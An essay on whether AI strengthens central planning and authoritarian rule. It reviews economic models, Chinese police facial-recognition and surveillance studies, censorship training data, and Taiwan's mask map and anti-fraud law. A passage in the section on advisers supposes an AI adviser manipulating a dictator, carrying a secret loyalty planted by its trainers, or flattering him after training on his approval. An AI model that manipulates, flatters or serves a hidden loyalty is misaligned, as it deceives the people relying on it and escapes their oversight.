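Headquarters also makes more effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even when λ is somewhat lower than this. A λ above 2.5 is enough to make central ownership better if managers could earn half as much alone, and a λ above 1.3 is enough if they could earn only a tenth as much.

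Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's problem by supposing that a café is worthless without knowledge that only its manager can hold. Headquarters then gains no bargaining power by owning the café, while a manager who doesn't own it has nothing to fall back on and puts in less effort. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large λ is.

AI could change this by putting the manager's knowledge into a form that headquarters can store and copy. A model can learn from sales records, transcripts and recordings of skilled workers, and may pick up habits the workers never put into words. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

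Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If there are N cafés and it can keep track of K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafés whose managers could each earn a tenth as much alone, λ has to exceed 5.5 if headquarters can follow only 20 cafés. If AI lets it follow all 100, the threshold falls to 1.1.

### From café chains to countries

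In this model, knowledge can be hard to move but is never false, so no manager hides a bad month or reports the sales that headquarters hoped for. A café chain can also check its decisions against prices, because it buys flour and sells coffee in markets it does not control. A state that owned everything would have no such prices. The economist Ludwig von Mises raised this objection to socialism before Hayek did. The objection applies much more to the Soviet Union than to China, where companies trade in markets.

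In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, another economist, Goldfarb, replies that AI could move knowledge the other way, from headquarters to local businesses. In many franchises, headquarters staff have the skill in marketing and supply, while local staff follow a manual. With a good enough AI model, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation challenge as teams without it. He also questions drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms.

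Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could spread knowledge from headquarters to the rest of an organisation, but they expect headquarters to keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. The outcome Goldfarb describes also requires many people to have access to good models. They have it for now, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

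The historical evidence is consistent with the claim that pooling information leads to better decisions, but does not prove it. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to work out when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But chains also grow by buying rivals, so their growth is weak evidence that they make better decisions. Most of that growth also came before modern AI. When Anthropic let a language model run a small shop in 2025, the shop failed to make a profit, though that model was much weaker than today's.

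Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local decisions may be better in turbulent times, when people have to react quickly. This is a larger concession than it looks, because Hayek thought that economic problems arise only from changes in circumstances. He would have said that turbulence is when a planner's ability matters.

Central control could also reduce the supply of local knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models people who add a little to shared knowledge when they study their own circumstances. In the model, good personal advice from AI agents leads people to put less effort into learning, and shared knowledge declines. A café manager who only carries out instructions could similarly put less effort into learning. Headquarters would have an excellent record of what its managers knew when it took over their decisions, but would gain less and less new local knowledge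 from them afterwards.

### What police data did for Chinese software firms

The best evidence that state records are useful comes from China's facial recognition industry. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) identified 7,837 firms in the industry and matched them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A firm that works for the police can gain access to street video it could not buy elsewhere. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

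Beraja and colleagues compared only firms that had won police contracts, because firms that win them may be better or better connected than firms that don't. They called a contract data-rich if the local authorities had bought more high-resolution cameras per inhabitant than the median prefecture, and data-scarce if those authorities had bought fewer. They counted the software products that each firm registered before and after its first contract.

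In the three years after a data-scarce contract, firms produced about 5.8 more commercial software products than the general trend would predict. Firms with data-rich contracts produced a further 1.9, or 20.2% of what firms had produced before. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 2.9, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For government software, the additional gain was 2.9 products, or 51.9%. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference.

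This supports part of Harari's argument. A state that collects a great deal of video can help its companies build more products, including some for shops instead of the police. But Beraja and colleagues measured software, and a country with excellent facial recognition can still have a terrible housing policy. Street video is also unusually reliable data, because people rarely disguise their faces but may well change what they say to please an official.

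### Officials and advisers with reasons to mislead

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI may leave dictators more deluded than before. Every government has to find out whether its policies worked. In a democracy, voters and critics tell it. Autocrats have relied on informers, petitions and secret opinion surveys, and machine learning may seem to them a safer substitute for open debate.

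In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) argues that data-driven authoritarianism will work less well than its supporters expect, because officials adjust the figures on which their careers depend. Suppose a harvest report passes through five levels of administration and each level adds 10%. The capital then receives a figure 61% too high (1.1⁵ = 1.61). A model trained on such reports would learn the exaggeration.

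Errors can also reinforce themselves. If police send more officers to one district because a model forecasts crime there, they will record more crime there, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecast. Farrell expects such loops to do more damage under authoritarian rule because fewer people can criticise them openly. He describes the 2022 essay's arguments as "plausibility claims", and none of this shows how large the damage would be.

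Even accurate reports are of little use without capable people to act on them, and a dictator has a reason to avoid such people. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) model a ruler who picks a chief minister, or vizier, whom plotters may later try to recruit. An able vizier can tell which plots will succeed and join only those.

As a simplified example, suppose that 30% of plots would succeed with the vizier's help, and that the vizier gains 1 by joining a successful plot and loses 2 by joining a failed one. A vizier who can't tell which plots will succeed expects 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1 from treason, and so stays loyal. One who can always tell betrays the ruler 30% of the time. Insecure rulers therefore have good reason to choose loyal but mediocre advisers.

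The best argument that AI would improve a dictator's decisions may be that an AI adviser could be competent without wanting to take power. But the dictator has to know that the adviser is loyal and competent, and his mediocre ministers cannot check this. That makes it easier for an AI to take control of the dictatorship by manipulating him, as Harari warns.

An AI adviser could capture a dictator even if it had no ambitions of its own. Whoever trains the adviser could give it a secret loyalty. Developers could also make it a flatterer by accident if they trained it on the dictator's approval. OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o flatter its users, and they complained. A dictator's staff would have to tell him that his favourite adviser was flattering him, and Egorov and Sonin's model suggests that few of them would be able to notice.

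### When people hide what they think

Citizens can mislead a government as well. The expected squared error of a survey is

bias² + variance/n

where n is the number of people who answer and the variance measures how much their answers differ. Bias is the error that would remain however many people answered.

Suppose 40% of a population disapproves of the government, and 15 in every 100 people disapprove but say they approve, so the government records only 25% disapproval. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points.

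| Survey | People answering | Bias | Sampling error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest poll | 1,000 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Frightened poll | 1,000 | 15 | 1.4 | 15.1 |
| Frightened census | 1 billion | 15 | Practically 0 | 15.0 |

Asking a million times as many frightened people improves the estimate by less than a tenth of a point. On average, an honest random poll of 11 people would come slightly closer to the truth than the census.

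Valerie Bradley, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three US surveys with official COVID-19 vaccination counts in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*, 2021). A survey that researchers ran through Facebook received about 250,000 responses a week, yet in May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. An Axios–Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people a week, which selected its respondents more carefully, was much closer. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a survey of 250,000 people could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10.

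The main problem was who answered, whereas in the census of frightened people it is what they say, but both count as bias in the formula. Big datasets can mislead democracies too, but democracies are more likely to find out because separate organisations collect and publish their own figures. A ruler who forbids independent polls loses the means of discovering that the official poll is wrong.

People hide more when they have more to fear, so the government cannot measure the 15-point bias once and add it back to every later figure. Suppose that after a crackdown true disapproval rises from 40% to 50% of the population, while the share of the population concealing it rises from 15% to 27%. Recorded disapproval falls from 25% to 23%, and the crackdown appears to have made the government more popular.

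### What censorship does to training data

The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested whether this problem carries over to AI. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang found that the more censorship and repression there had been beforehand, the less accurate AI was as a censor. Training on more data from the censored network hardly improved its accuracy.

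Suppose, for example, that 5% of a million posts would criticise the government if people felt free to write, which would give a model 50,000 examples to learn from. Censorship and fear reduce that to 1,000. The government could get back to 50,000 by collecting fifty times as many posts, but these would come from the same cautious writers using the same safe phrases. The model would still be poor at recognising what angry people write when they stop being careful.

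Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control. Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments have a hidden dependence on freer societies for accurate information.

Foreign posts are only a partial remedy. People who write on Twitter from abroad have different worries from people in a Chinese city, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how critics inside China keep inventing puns, euphemisms and soundalike words to get past the censors. General language models have since been trained on huge amounts of uncensored text, so they may already contain much of what Yang added, but they would still need fresh examples to recognise the latest puns.

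Yang tested censorship, a much narrower task than governing. A censor that misses some critical posts can still delete many others. Another of Farrell's readers objected that the Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion, with help from local officials and informers. Poor information may therefore harm the country more than the ruler.

### Watching people instead of asking them

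A government that distrusts what people tell it could watch what they do. This often works for physical facts. Satellites can photograph a harvest before five levels of officials have exaggerated its size, and electricity meters give some idea of whether a factory is running. Harari's example of medical research is similar, since people can't change their DNA to please the government. Pooled records should help most with questions like these, although a patient who expects punishment for being ill may stay away from the clinic.

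Opinions are harder to observe. To learn which shopping or travel habits go with discontent, a model needs examples of people already known to be discontented. Those examples come from arrests, informers and social media posts, so the model learns the old bias from them. People also adapt. Someone who knows that the police track phones can leave theirs at home, and someone who attends a rally because an employer insisted looks much like an enthusiast.

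Past behaviour may also be a poor guide to what people will do in a crisis. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once enough others have started. One person needs nobody else, another needs one rioter, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The person who needs nobody starts, the others join in turn, and all 100 riot. But if the person who needed one rioter instead needs two, the person who needs nobody riots alone. The two crowds might have behaved identically until that day, in which case a government with a complete record of their movements and purchases could not tell which one it faced.

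Even with better predictions, a ruler would still have to decide when to act on them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026) argues that a low threshold for repression leads to harmless people being punished and causes a backlash, while a high one lets real threats go unnoticed. It describes China as swinging between tightening control and suddenly loosening it.

China's 2022 protests against pandemic lockdowns show that a government can collect a great deal of information and still fail to prevent a crisis. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that the protests grew over months despite extensive surveillance and online censorship. The government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks of the largest demonstrations, though by then the virus was also spreading too fast to contain.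 Its leaders may not have realised how angry people were, or they may have known for months and seen no reason to change course until crowds were in the streets.

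## Whether AI surveillance keeps authoritarian governments in power

The Chinese government gave up its lockdowns in 2022 but stayed in power, so whether AI prolongs dictatorships is a separate question from whether it improves their decisions. Most of the research is about China, where economists and political scientists have measured how protests and arrests changed after the police bought new technology.

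### Whether facial recognition reduces protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with the government contracts that three of them had used to study Chinese software firms. The unrest records come from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports, which lists 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The researchers counted these events by prefecture (the level of government below the province) and quarter. They also identified 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition firms.

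Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

This makes the effect of the technology hard to measure. If troubled places buy the most AI, a simple comparison could suggest that facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police purchases cannot influence. On days when people were protesting somewhere else in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether a given prefecture would have unrest too. The researchers then asked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police had already accumulated more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

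unrest = 0.92W − 0.01A − 0.23(W × A)

where W is how far the weather favours unrest and A is the stock of police facial recognition contracts at the end of the previous quarter. All three quantities are in standard deviations from the average. The full equation also removes lasting differences between prefectures and anything that affected the whole country in the same quarter.

In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest adds about 17 events in a quarter. With one standard deviation more AI, the same weather adds about 13, a reduction of roughly 25%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no reduction to about 50%. In average weather, the extra AI makes hardly any difference, so facial recognition seems to have reduced surges of unrest more than everyday protest. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events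 a quarter, so a few places with very large surges probably strongly influence the result.

Several checks support the conclusion that police AI reduced unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks did not reduce it, which makes it less likely that places with more AI had less unrest simply because they were better governed. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but cameras and facial recognition together reduced it more than facial recognition alone. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers the following year and gave more of their recruits desk jobs, which fits Harari's argument about the secret police's staffing problem.

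GDELT counts only unrest that journalists report. If the police forces with the most AI are also the best at keeping protests out of the news, the technology will look more effective than it is. Beraja and colleagues answer that censors generally tolerate reports of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. But fewer protests need not mean less discontent, since people may stay home out of fear.

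The method removes everything that affects all prefectures at once, so it also cannot show whether AI would contain a nationwide wave of protest. Beraja and colleagues do not believe AI is the main reason for China's political stability, though they add "(yet)".

### What the police contracts did for the firms

Beraja and colleagues also asked whether unrest helps the firms that sell the technology. They called a police contract politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. In the two years after their first such contract, firms produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of those were for commercial customers.

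To account for political connections, the researchers compared these firms with ones that had won contracts from other public bodies in similarly troubled places. The police contractors still produced about 10 more products. After adjustment for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues argue that this adjustment goes too far, because the money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm.

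"AI-tocracy" concludes that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other. Unrest leads the police to buy software, the firms that sell it use the data and revenue to improve their products, and the improved products help suppress the next round of unrest. The paper does not treat this cycle as inevitable, since entrepreneurs have less reason to innovate if the government might seize their companies.

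### Arrests instead of public spending

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) asks how a dictatorship changes its methods once it can identify its opponents. A few determined opponents organise protests, which many moderates may join. A government that cannot tell the two groups apart can spend money on welfare and services to keep the moderates content, but arresting the organisers may be cheaper if it can find them.

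To put the argument in simplified form, suppose that a county has k organisers, that an arrest costs c, including the anger it causes, and that a share q of arrests catch an organiser. The police then need k/q arrests. If enough public spending to prevent a protest would cost B, arrests are cheaper when

q > kc/B

If there are 100 organisers, each arrest costs 50,000 yuan and benefits cost 20 million yuan in total, the two options cost the same when 25% of arrests catch an organiser. Police who catch an organiser in one arrest out of ten would spend 50 million yuan to catch all 100, so the benefits are cheaper. If surveillance raises their success rate to one in two, arrests cost 10 million yuan and become the cheaper option.

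Xu tested this with China's Golden Shield Project, which linked population records to identity checks in hotels and railway stations and to internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Counties in the early prefectures then spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. These figures exclude most of the money for the surveillance system, which came from the central government. In a direct comparison of budgets, Xu estimated that the average county spent about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million yuan less on welfare than it would have without the system. Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. The budget data end in 2007, too soon to show whether the change lasted.

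In the second phase, the government installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu used a database of political prisoners that a US congressional commission compiles from human rights groups' lists. Each pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, almost doubling the county average of 0.13. Across all 660 counties, that comes to about 63 more people a year, in a population of perhaps 330 million. The true number is probably higher, since human rights groups cannot hear of every arrest.

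By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. Other counties may also have installed their own cameras, since the government intended the pilots as demonstrations.

The evidence on services in the second phase is mixed. Pilot counties had fewer hospital beds than Xu would have expected and grew less grain and cotton, but the numbers of schoolchildren and welfare centres did not change significantly. Harvests are a poor measure of public spending, and they might have fallen because pilot counties were losing farmland to cities.

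Surveillance may also work by deterring people whom the police never arrest. Xu later found that digital surveillance discourages political participation, based on experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion (summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar*, 2022). Xu expects it to meet little resistance because people find it unintrusive. But Chen and Zhan report in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that its effect on everyday obedience in China weakens as people get used to it and reassess the risk.

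### Language models in policing and censorship

Beraja and colleagues' data on contracts end in 2019, and Xu's data on prisoners end in 2017. Chinese police have since begun to use models that can interpret scenes as well as match faces. For the Financial Times investigation *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, Olcott (2026) examined 12 police tenders. Older systems could retrieve footage of a person automatically only if police had an image of them. With newer products from the camera maker Hikvision, an officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and receive the relevant video. The systems also send alerts about gathering crowds and people who linger on bridges.

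Surveillance equipment is cheap. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan province, budgeted 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras and their software, or about $760 per camera. Chips in the cameras or nearby servers now do more of the processing, so the police depend less on central data centres.

*The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), found that many police bureaus announced that year that they had adopted DeepSeek's models. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said the models could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Researchers at the University of Oxford describe police in Yunnan province using DeepSeek to forecast crimes such as thefts during holidays. Protests are probably harder to forecast than thefts, because large protests are rarer and so provide fewer examples.

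These announcements may exaggerate what the systems can do. In The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, a director at iFlytek said that its software could infer when a caller was describing a crime indirectly. This is the seller's own claim, and it includes no error rate. Ryan and colleagues judge that the use of generative AI in China's city surveillance systems is still at a relatively early stage.

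iFlytek also sells to the courts, where AI can make the process faster but hardly more certain. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, and the conviction rate was 99.7%.

Censorship depends much more heavily on AI. Ryan and colleagues report that automated systems find and delete banned material within seconds. Chinese law requires companies to censor their own users, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller firms. Companies still advertise for human censors because software lacks their cultural and political judgement. The government is also paying for models that can monitor content in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, since companies have little commercial reason to build them.

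Chinese developers have to censor their models too. Under a national standard, they are to exclude any training data source with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable" content. When the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 about Xi Jinping or the events of 4 June 1989, the model avoided answering. Such censorship could affect far more people than arrests do if people come to rely on these models to learn about politics. But nobody has yet measured whether it makes them more loyal to the government.

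### Sales to other governments

Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals among the Chinese firms they studied. Firms that won politically motivated police contracts were three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with contracts from other public bodies. Companies in democracies also sell this technology. Beraja and colleagues' source also lists deals for German security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau, and Israeli software for Brazil's federal police.

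Uganda's government used Huawei's facial recognition to crack down on dissent after protests and explored connecting it to tax and immigration records, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). But President Yoweri Museveni took power in 1986, about three decades before he had this technology, so other things must explain most of his time in office.

Governments that buy the same equipment as China may also get much less from it if their identity records are incomplete and they have few officers to respond to alerts. China's Golden Shield Project connected its cameras to national population records, and Beraja and colleagues found that cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest.

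### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the residents and delayed the firefighters, which officials denied. Crowds gathered in Ürümqi the next day, and in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities that weekend. Many people held up blank sheets of paper. Some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down.

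Xinjiang is one of the most closely watched places in the world, yet surveillance did not prevent a protest there. Protesters held up blank paper, which gave censors no words to search for, and many of them had no history of activism. Minxin Pei, a specialist in Chinese surveillance, told Olcott that the older system is "reactive" and bad at understanding the intentions of people the police are not already watching.

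Surveillance was more useful to the police once the protests had begun. Officers filled the meeting places and searched people's phones for foreign apps. Participants in Beijing told journalists that the police had apparently traced them through their phones' locations. The street protests ended within days, but the police went on detaining participants for weeks.

On 7 December the government abandoned most of its lockdown rules, perhaps because of the protests or because the virus was already out of control. In Xu's terms, it combined a concession to the public with a few targeted arrests. The arrests may have helped the government make the concession without looking weak, because potential organisers saw that they could still go to prison.

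### Divided databases and self-interested officials

A national surveillance system also depends on thousands of local governments with their own budgets and interests. Olcott describes ageing cameras and incompatible software platforms. Some authorities have paid late or not at all, and Hikvision withdrew from five contracts in Xinjiang in 2024, reportedly over payment. The tenders Olcott reviewed ranged from about 1 million to 10 million yuan per district, which suggests police are adding AI to old networks instead of replacing them.

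Some regions are linking their records. In 2021 Guangdong province launched a portal that let governments across the region around Hong Kong and Macau recognise one another's identity and household records, which also helps the police, according to the Journal of Democracy. However, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) do not specify which models government bodies should choose, so incompatible systems may persist. This fragmentation does not necessarily benefit citizens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six systems in different countries, found that fragmented systems can also escape oversight.

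Local officials can use surveillance to hide problems that the central government has an interest in knowing about, since their promotion depends partly on keeping order. Xu describes how the Golden Shield system alerts local police when a blacklisted petitioner buys a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, so they can stop the journey. This prevents the complaint from reaching officials who might have dealt with it.

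In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou misused the health codes that people needed to travel during the pandemic. They gave red codes, which were supposed to indicate a risk of infection, to 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their savings. The officials wanted to keep the customers from protesting. The news caused national outrage, and the city punished five people. Hundreds of customers still protested in July, and the authorities soon began to repay the smaller depositors.

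AI surveillance also works alongside older methods. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a merger of digital technology and grassroots organisations. If a neighbourhood committee hears about a planned protest and the police then use cameras to find the organiser, it is hard to say how much AI contributed to the result.

### What would show that surveillance prolongs a regime's life

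A ruler can know who his enemies are and still lose power. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and even more informers in a country of 16 million, but the regime collapsed in 1989 after the Soviet Union declined to send troops and East German officials decided not to shoot the demonstrators. Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in August 2024 when the army would not suppress protests, and Bashar al-Assad fled Syria that December when his army stopped fighting. North Korea's government has lasted since 1948, for most of that time without AI.

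Comparisons of many countries find a link between digital repression and the survival of authoritarian governments. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) reports that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average. Its measure of digital repression includes internet shutdowns and censorship as well as surveillance. The link also may not be causal, because rich and well-organised governments can afford more technology and might have outlasted the others even without it.

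A better test would compare similar dictatorships that received the same technology at different times for reasons unrelated to their domestic problems, such as a foreign lender's timetable. Researchers would need to record whether the rulers lost power, including through coups, as well as how often people protested. If protests declined, anonymous surveys could show whether people had become satisfied or were still discontented but afraid to protest.

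Even then, the effect might be too small to detect. Suppose a dictatorship has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, roughly the rate in Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright's count, and mass protest accounts for one percentage point of that. It would last about 33 years on average (1/0.03). If surveillance cut the danger from protest by a quarter, as facial recognition did for surges of unrest in China, the annual risk would fall to 2.75% and the average would rise to about 36 years. If surveillance removed the danger from protest completely, the average would be 50 years.

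Researchers would need about 70,000 years of observations from dictatorships with the technology, and as many from those without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller change at the usual 5% significance level. If half of the world's roughly 90 dictatorships had the technology, collecting that much evidence would take more than 1,500 years. Detecting even the larger change would take about 85 years. Researchers will therefore have to look for earlier signs, such as whether protests spread less once they start, and whether rulers catch more of the officers who plan to desert them.

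## How quickly Taiwan has fixed problems, and which ones

Most of the evidence that a democracy can repair harms as fast as Tang says comes from Taiwan. Three cases have dates that can be used to check this claim. A shortage of face masks in 2020 took days to fix, and undisclosed political advertising in 2018 took about a year. Fraudulent advertisements that used fake images of celebrities took four months by Tang's account, but at least 20 months counting from the first press report.

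### The mask map

When people began hoarding masks in early 2020, Howard Wu, a programmer in Tainan, made an online map where friends and relatives could mark the shops that still had some. So many people used it that within two days Wu owed Google $20,000 for its mapping service and had to shut the site. In the conversation that Barmé reprinted, Tang recalls using the map and telling the premier that the government should "trust citizens with open data". On 6 February, a few days after Wu's map appeared, the government began rationing masks through pharmacies. It published each pharmacy's stock, updated every 30 seconds, and more than a hundred programmers used the data to build maps, chatbots and voice assistants.

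Buyers could check the stock figures themselves. A customer showed a health insurance card, bought the ration of masks, and a few minutes later could look up whether the pharmacy's listed stock had fallen by the number bought. If it had risen, the customer could ring the epidemic hotline. Analysts used the same data to show which districts had too many masks and which had too few. People who worked long hours could not get to a pharmacy while it was open. The government took about five weeks to fix this second problem, letting them order online and collect their masks from convenience stores from 12 March.

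Nearly all of this is Tang's own account, and some of it is imprecise. Tang says that more than half the population, 10 million people, used the tools, but 10 million is about 43% of Taiwan's population. The map saved people pointless queuing but didn't increase the supply of masks. The government did that by banning exports, buying up the factories' output and paying for new production lines. It could publish a live count only because it already had one, since a single public insurer covers almost everybody and pharmacies already had its card readers.

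### Political advertising without a new law

Taiwan's mayoral elections on 24 November 2018 exposed the gap in its campaign finance records. Facebook opened its records of political advertising in Taiwan about a year later, two months before the presidential election of 11 January 2020.

Tang credits the threat of public disapproval, but the companies were already moving towards disclosing or restricting political advertisements. Facebook had run a public archive of them in the United States since May 2018 and was extending it to other countries. Twitter stopped political advertising worldwide in November 2019, so Taiwan's pressure cannot explain that decision. Facebook also had little revenue at stake, as its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that autumn that he expected political advertisements to bring in less than 0.5% of the company's total.

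A company that opens its records voluntarily still controls how people search them. Carrier Management (2025) reprinted a Reuters investigation into internal documents from Meta, Facebook's owner. In several countries, Meta looked for the scam advertisements that regulators were likely to find in its public Ad Library and removed them, which made the problem look smaller than it was. The article does not list Taiwan among these countries. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

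### The assembly and the fraud law

Public pressure worked less well against fraud, which earned the platforms more money. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that investment scams more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. By May 2023, according to the newspaper, Taiwan's financial regulator was planning to make platforms liable for fraudulent investment advertisements. Between January 2023 and July 2024, police ordered platforms to remove 140,000 fake advertisements, and a police officer wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that over 90% of them were videos on Facebook and YouTube. On 4 July 2024 Meta promised the government that it would prioritise removing such material, but a commentator in the same paper found many scams on Facebook afterwards.

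Meanwhile, the Ministry of Digital Affairs held an alignment assembly, an online deliberation where a sample of citizens considers rules for AI. It sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and got 1,760 usable replies, less than 1%. The organisers chose participants from the respondents to match the population by sex, age and region, and also invited some digital professionals. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met in 44 online groups, watched short briefings and questioned experts. Of these, 436 answered a questionnaire both before and after, according to Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

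The participants were much better educated than the public. *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' report on the assembly, found that 88% had a college or postgraduate education. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the organisers' target of 54%. After the discussions, 85% supported large fines for platforms that damage the integrity of information by misusing AI, and 84% wanted the government to suspend offending AI systems until their owners had corrected them. Both figures had been about 90% beforehand, so deliberation slightly reduced support for these measures.

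Tang gives the assembly a larger role. In a podcast interview with Hala Hanna, which Graham published as *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine*, Tang said that its members wanted advertisers to sign their advertisements digitally and platforms to compensate victims of unsigned ones. They also wanted the government to slow TikTok's connection by a further 1% for every day it ignored the rules. The ministry's list of survey results contains none of these proposals, though participants may have raised them in their groups. The ministry says only that the results "correspond" to a fraud bill from the cabinet. The financial regulator had proposed liability ten months earlier, so the assembly probably showed politicians that strict rules would be popular rather than inventing those rules.

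The government published drafts in May, and the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July. It took effect on 31 July 2024, and in September the ministry designated four foreign advertising platforms that had to comply, as Global Compliance News (2024) reported. The ministry now works with Meta, Google, TikTok and the messaging company LINE. Their main duties are to:

- verify who places and who pays for an advertisement, and disclose both;
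- remove fraudulent advertisements within 24 hours of an official notice;
- give the authorities the advertiser's details;
- appoint a legal representative if they have no office in Taiwan.

The bill also required a label on any advertisement containing an AI-generated image of a person. Digital signatures are optional. The Taipei Times lists them as one of several permitted ways to check identities, including appearing in person.

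The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry first used its power to fine in May 2025, when it ordered Meta to pay NT$1 million (about $33,000) for failing to disclose who was behind some advertisements. The response time depends on which start and end dates are used.

| Starting point | Until the law took effect | Until the first fine |
|---|---|---|
| Press report that investment scams had tripled, November 2022 | 20 months | 30 months |
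| Financial regulator's plan, May 2023 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Citizens' assembly, March 2024 | 4 months | 14 months |

Taiwan's legislature can pass a law in about four months once the government wants one. The top row of the table is the relevant one for people losing their savings.

Enforcement then needed fixing too. Taipei's city government was sending Meta its removal notices on paper, and complained twice in the summer of 2025 that Meta had missed the 24-hour deadline, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Electronic notices began that July. Meta's fines eventually totalled NT$18.5 million, or about $600,000, which the company earns in roughly two minutes. Blocking a service altogether is a stronger sanction, and the government used it in December 2025 against the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, which had refused its security demands. Blocking could also silence lawful speech,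 so courts need to be able to overrule it.

### Whether the fraud disappeared or moved

Tang exaggerated in telling the AI Now Institute that there were "just no deepfake ads anymore" on Taiwan's social media in 2025. Tang's later statement, on archive.tw and to Hanna, that such scams fell by more than 94% is close to the official count. According to the ministry's performance report for 2025, software that scans online advertisements found 38,139 that impersonated somebody in the worst week of 2024 and about 2,278 a week in December 2025. The December figure is 94% lower but still amounts to more than 300 a day.

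Starting from the worst week makes the fall look larger. If a typical week in 2024 had half as many as that week, the reduction would be 88%. The number may also have risen again during 2025, because in June the ministry told reporters it was below 1,000 a week, according to the Taipei Times. Still, an outside test suggests identity checks keep many scammers out. In an account published by the Taipei Times in December 2025, a journalist who tried to place mock investment scams on Meta's platforms could target the United States, Britain, the European Union, India or Brazil, but not Taiwan or Singapore, where advertisers must prove who they are.

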